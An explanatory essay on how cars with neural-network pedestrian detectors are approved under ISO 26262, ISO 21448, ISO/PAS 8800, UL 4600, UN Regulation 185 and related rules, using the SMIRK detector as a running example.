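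A pedestrian detector like SMIRK's has no table of correct answers, because its camera can produce far too many different images to list and nobody has the right answers for them. Engineers could store every test image that the detector gets wrong, but a stored image would help only if the camera recorded exactly the same image again.

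## Getting a vehicle with learned perception approved

Authorities in the European Union approve cars that detect pedestrians with neural networks, even though these detectors have no table of correct answers and no proof that they will recognise everyone they must. Since July 2026, the EU's Regulation 2019/2144 has required automatic emergency braking for pedestrians on all new cars, and many of those cars use neural networks for it. The claim that unverifiable networks block certification is therefore too broad. It is closest to true for ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which carmakers generally follow although it is not a law.

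### Integrity levels and the V model

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers apply ISO 26262. The engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate each one by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and by how well the driver can control it. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D.

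The standard's table is equivalent to adding three ratings: severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 (easy to control) to 3 (barely controllable). A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Suppose engineers give ghost braking (braking without cause) on a busy road the highest rating on all three scales, for a total of 10 and level D. They might rate a missed pedestrian 3 for severity but only 2 for exposure and 2 for controllability, because people seldom step in front of the car and the driver can still brake. That totals 7, which gives level A. Ghost braking would then fall under the strictest rules, although SMIRK's developers consider a missed pedestrian more severe.

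A higher level requires more rigorous work. Engineers turn each hazard into a safety goal, refine the goal into requirements for the software and its parts, and then write the code. They test in the opposite order, from single units up to the whole system, which is why they call this the V model. Salay and colleagues point out that the model depends on a complete specification at every step, but a training set is never complete. Training doesn't count as verification, because it fits the network to the same examples an assessor would check it against.

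### Methods that lose their meaning

ISO 26262 lists 75 software development techniques, 34 of them for individual software units. Salay and colleagues assessed whether engineers could use those 34 on a learned component and found that about 40 per cent do not apply. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a list of weights. Engineers would have to adapt other techniques, such as the walk-through, in which a programmer explains the code to colleagues step by step. Techniques that treat the unit as a black box still work, including tests at the edges of the permitted input range. Fault injection also works, and for a network it can mean breaking connections or changing weights at random.

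A code reviewer can read the program that multiplies SMIRK's weights by pixel values, and may find a mistake in it, but the code doesn't show which images the network classifies as pedestrians. Tracing a requirement to code fails for the same reason.

Branch coverage measures how many of a program's decisions the tests have exercised in both directions. For SMIRK's rule about the time to collision, two tests are enough, one above four seconds and one below. A program that runs a ReLU network typically computes every ReLU with the same line of code. A single image makes some of the ReLUs' inputs positive and others negative, so it covers both branches of that line and can achieve complete coverage on its own.

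Counting each ReLU separately is stricter but still weak. In the toy network y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the input (0.5, 0.2) switches both ReLUs on and (−0.5, 0.5) switches both off. These two tests cover all four branches, but neither switches the first ReLU on and the second off. That happens at inputs such as (0.3, 0.7), where the network follows a different formula.

ISO 26262 does not require a proof. Even at levels C and D, the second edition (2018) only recommends formal verification of software units, while it highly recommends inspection and tests based on requirements. Conventional brake software is accepted because people can read it and compare it with complete requirements. A neural network has neither readable rules nor complete requirements, so people can't use this usual substitute for a proof.

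### Open questions in the Swedish car industry

Borg and colleagues discussed these problems in six workshops with Swedish industry partners, including the truck maker AB Volvo. The workshops left basic questions open, such as whether a network is a software unit or a component, how much test coverage is sufficient, and which measures of accuracy belong in the requirements. Another was whether engineers may treat a wrong classification like a hardware failure, for which ISO 26262 sets target rates.

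Engineers already accept that hardware sometimes fails, which is the appeal of comparing a network's errors to hardware failures. The hardware target for level D is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. To meet it, a network processing ten images a second would have to make less than one dangerous error per 3.6 trillion images, whereas SMIRK's developers allow one false detection per thousand images. Networks also fail differently from worn parts, which break at unpredictable moments. A network repeats its mistake whenever it receives the same image, so its failure rate depends on the images it encounters.

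In Borg and colleagues' summer 2017 survey, 29 of 49 practitioners said their organisations found it particularly challenging to verify and validate machine learning. Only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared for it. Respondents rated simulated test cases as the most promising remedy. The survey is weak evidence of how carmakers work today because it is small and old, and its respondents came from the researchers' own network and LinkedIn groups.

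ISO 26262 also partly eases the problem by letting engineers split a demanding requirement between two sufficiently independent parts and give the stricter share to the simpler one. Borg and colleagues describe a proposal by Heckemann and colleagues in which a complex control function needs only ordinary quality management, because a simple "safety cage" around it meets the higher level. This could work for ghost braking, since a short program can block braking unless the radar detects an object. It doesn't help when the network misses pedestrians, because no short program can find them.

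Borg and colleagues doubted that quick fixes to ISO 26262 would close the gap and thought that doing so would probably take new standards, and several have since appeared.

### Standards for systems that work as designed

A detector that misses someone in a dark coat may be working as designed. In that case there is no malfunction, so the hazard falls outside ISO 26262. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers it instead. Developers classify driving situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. To find unknown hazards, they search for conditions that trigger a weakness, such as a dark coat in front of a dark hedge. They then improve the design to remove the hazard and retest the system. Unfamiliar inputs can still cause hazards that nobody has found, so developers must also use analysis and tests to argue that these are rare enough to keep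 the remaining risk within a set limit.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to the AI parts of road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the network and its datasets, test the network, plan how to monitor it in use, and combine the results into an argument that it is safe enough. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a preliminary document that ISO must replace with a full standard or withdraw within six years.

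UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products. Philip Koopman was one of its main authors. Under the standard, the developer writes a safety case, and assessors check whether the case covers long lists of possible problems. The standard doesn't set a test distance or a pass mark.

Developers increasingly rely on simulators for the evidence in such arguments. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, there was no internationally agreed method for judging whether a simulator is trustworthy until November 2026. ISO/PAS 34506 now provides one, covering how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. An assessor of SMIRK could rebuild several hundred photographed street scenes in the simulator and run the detector on both versions. If the detector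 missed 4 per cent of the simulated pedestrians and 12 per cent of the real ones, simulated results could not be used to show that it meets the 7 per cent limit.

None of these documents requires a proof that a network recognises pedestrians:

| Document | Subject | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, second edition (2018) | malfunctions | complete requirements, reviews and tests; proof is optional |
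| ISO 21448 (2022) | hazards without a malfunction | analysis, tests and an argument about the remaining risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | requirements for data and network, tests and an argument |
| UL 4600, third edition (2023) | autonomous vehicles | an argument with supporting evidence, which assessors review |
| ISO/PAS 34506 (2026) | simulators | evidence that simulated tests are credible |

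### A safety case in practice

SMIRK's published safety case follows AMLAS, a template for machine learning from the University of York. Its main claim is that the detector is acceptably safe within its operational design domain. The developers support this with narrower claims, each with its own evidence. They claim that the requirements limit the dangerous errors, citing their analysis of missed pedestrians and ghost braking, and that the data fit the requirements, citing a matrix that links the two. They use test results to support the claim that the trained network meets its targets, and simulated drives to support the claim that it still does so within the whole system.

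An assessor has to examine both the evidence and the inferences drawn from it. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of the pedestrians in a test. This supports the claim that it will miss at most 7 per cent in use only if the test images resemble those it will encounter in use. SMIRK's developers can make that assumption because SMIRK runs only in the simulator that produced the images. A carmaker would need data from real roads. Safety engineers call a fact that undermines such an inference a defeater. Only one of SMIRK's eight human figures is a child, which would be a defeater for a car that drives past schools.

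Writing down the argument in a safety case makes weak steps easier to find, but doesn't strengthen them. The developer writes the safety case and wants it accepted, so finding those steps depends heavily on the assessor's skill and independence.

### What TÜV SÜD certified

On 22 October 2026, the German testing company TÜV SÜD awarded its first certificate for developing an automatic emergency braking system to Mobileye, a major supplier of camera-based driver assistance, according to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026). The auditors confirmed that Mobileye's development process complies with ISO 21448. They examined how the company identifies, assesses and reduces risks, including those caused by the limits of sensors and perception. Mobileye's chief safety officer, Almog Shany, said the auditors had looked at reproducible processes,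 systematic risk assessment and clearly defined responsibilities.

All of these describe how people at Mobileye work, not what the network reports for any image, so the certificate proves nothing about the network's outputs. "Certified" here refers to a process, whereas it usually refers to an output in research papers and to a vehicle in vehicle law.

An auditor who approved the training procedure shared by the 50 copies of ResNet-50 would have approved all of them, including the one that did worst on pixelated images.

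The audit is still useful. A company that has to search systematically for triggering conditions is more likely to test its detector on people in dark coats, and an outside auditor may notice if it hasn't. But nobody can tell from the certificate how many pedestrians the system misses. A carmaker that installs the system also still needs approval for the car.

### Selling a car in the United States

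American manufacturers declare compliance themselves, so no authority has to approve a perception network before the car goes on sale. As of May 2026 there was no federal safety rule for automated driving systems, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and may include chapters on safety cases and verification. It will take comments until at least the end of July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a catalogue of documents on vehicle regulation. Stricter federal rules do not seem close. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports that NHTSA spent the first half of the year pursuing regulatory relief for manufacturers.

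US regulation of emergency braking is based on how the car behaves. The disputed rule FMVSS 127 specifies track tests with pedestrian dummies. These tests work for any kind of software because they treat the car as a black box, but testers can run only a limited number of them. If a car passes 30 independent runs, the 3/n bound still allows a failure rate of about one in ten, and that bound applies only to dummies under the tested conditions.

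The agency's main power over a network comes after the vehicle is sold, when it can investigate crashes and demand a recall. Its inquiry into Tesla's cameras is an example. It can do this without a theory of how networks fail, but often only after people have been hurt.

### Type approval in Europe

In the European Union, an authority must first approve the vehicle type. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that help with steering, braking and accelerating while the driver remains responsible. Its text describes the provisions as "technologically neutral", so they apply in the same way whether a neural network or a conventional program recognises the road.

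The EU has had approval rules for self-driving vehicles since 2022, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Under the accompanying small-series scheme, carmakers can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. In March 2026 the Commission removed this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) explains that the technology is ready for large-scale use and that other rules now cover the steering and brakes of these cars.

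A car in this mode may not exceed 30 km/h. It must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that is in its path, crosses that path or cuts in. Low speed makes this requirement much easier to meet, though it sounds more demanding than any target for SMIRK. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car stops within 4.3 metres from 30 km/h, compared with 23.6 metres from 70 km/h. The car can also stop for any object, because an unnecessary stop in a car park rarely hurts anyone.

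The approval tests depend on the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object, for example, behind a curve or just below the top of a downward ramp, and the car has to stop in front of it. The manufacturer specifies the object, and the definition sets no maximum size, so a manufacturer whose detector overlooks toddlers could try to name an older child. The authority can refuse to accept this, because it sets the criteria for passing and can demand extra scenarios.

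### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026 a United Nations forum voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. The binding version, Regulation No. 185, will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries concerned object within six months of the United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier date for the rules, about a month after the article was published.

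There are two versions because countries belong to different agreements. The EU, Japan and other members of the 1958 agreement that apply Regulation 185 will recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong to the 1998 agreement, under which the forum adopted similar rules as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. That version has no legal force until a country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country can decline to do so if it gives the forum its reason in writing.

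Both versions apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain, at least for part of a journey. Emergency braking for a human driver, as in SMIRK, is outside their scope. For the systems they do cover, manufacturers need:

- a safety management system, which auditors inspect
- a safety case consisting of claims, arguments and evidence
- credible tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads
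- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use

The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes crashes by drunk and distracted people. Most comparisons of robotaxis with human drivers show only that the robotaxis crash less than average, which is not enough to show that they meet this standard.

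Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance figure. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a similar account that the working group's Japanese co-chair gave in March. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. An authority can therefore approve a vehicle whose network nobody has verified, but it has to judge the manufacturer's argument instead of comparing a test result with a pass mark. GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document of 13 November that is meant to help authorities and manufacturers apply the requirements consistently.

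### Stricter guidance for aircraft

Aviation authorities ask for more. The European agency EASA has published a concept paper on machine learning, which Christensen and colleagues summarise. It extends the V model into a W by adding steps for training and checking the network. Applicants must quantify how well the network generalises, verify it against a formal specification, and show that it behaves stably throughout its operational design domain, including in edge cases. The US Federal Aviation Administration has also issued initial guidance.

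A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can be on new data than on the data already seen. In its simplest form, it is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(N/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of independent examples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. N is the number of different networks the developers could have ended up with after seeing those examples. If they test one finished network on fresh images, N is 1 and the margin is the one Levy and Perl use. With δ = 0.05, about 15,000 images then give a margin of one percentage point.

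The bound is much harder to use with the training images, because the network was chosen to fit them. A network with 7.5 million parameters of 8 bits each has 60 million bits, so N can be as large as 2^60,000,000. The same margin then requires about 208 billion images. Sharper bounds exist, but they also assume that future images come from the same distribution as the measured ones, so they provide no guarantee for unfamiliar inputs.

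The formal specification is the greater obstacle for a camera network. Christensen and colleagues can provide one because their collision-avoidance table gives the right advice for every listed situation. For perception, they cite work on classifying runway signs, one of the few applications that researchers have shown to be compatible with conventional aviation methods. That work reaches level C, the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality. They write that standard verification and validation methods are insufficient at higher levels. If road authorities adopted EASA's objectives and applied them strictly to a braking system that could kill someone, there would be no established way for a pedestrian detector to meet them.

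### Are the present routes good enough?

Carmakers cannot get a detector approved as a component by proving that it recognises pedestrians. Nobody can state that property precisely, so no verifier can prove it. Carmakers use other routes to approval, which combine tests of the whole vehicle, audits of the company, safety cases and monitoring after the sale.

The car industry is largely satisfied with this. At the UN forum, the manufacturers' association OICA welcomed the new rules as a bridge between the two agreements and their different approval systems. Governments from Canada to China congratulated the working group. The argument for their view is that a car isn't dangerous just because one component lacks a proof, since other sensors and safeguards can compensate for that component's errors. Authorities also accept human drivers without proof of how they will respond to an unfamiliar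 scene.

Others regard the rules as unfinished. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, calls them the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology". A British paper dated 30 September, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, points out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. Assessors can hardly apply a rule consistently if it does not specify how to check compliance.

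In a paper of 2 October, Japan notes that investigators may be unable to reproduce an end-to-end driving system's behaviour or find the cause of a crash, and suggests considering special requirements. The topic is on the agenda of a working group that meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A pure end-to-end network is hard for an assessor to evaluate because it does not output pedestrian detections, so its safety case cannot include the rate at which it misses pedestrians.

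A Dutch proposal would rely even more on audits. Manufacturers would run an AI management system covering data, training, testing and changes, and authorities would not have to test the AI in each product or approve each model update. This would save much work because companies retrain their networks often. It is also risky because retraining can change how a network handles unfamiliar inputs even if its standard test score stays the same. A sensible compromise would be to let companies update without a new approval only if the new network passes a fixed set of difficult tests that the authority holds and the developers have never seen.

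Monitoring may not catch a bad update, although supporters of the present routes can argue that it will. Research presented by the European Commission looked for warning signs before a crash in records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the road user ahead was a fairly good indicator. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time. But a car can record its distance only to things it has detected, so a pedestrian whom all its sensors miss leaves no warning sign in the log.
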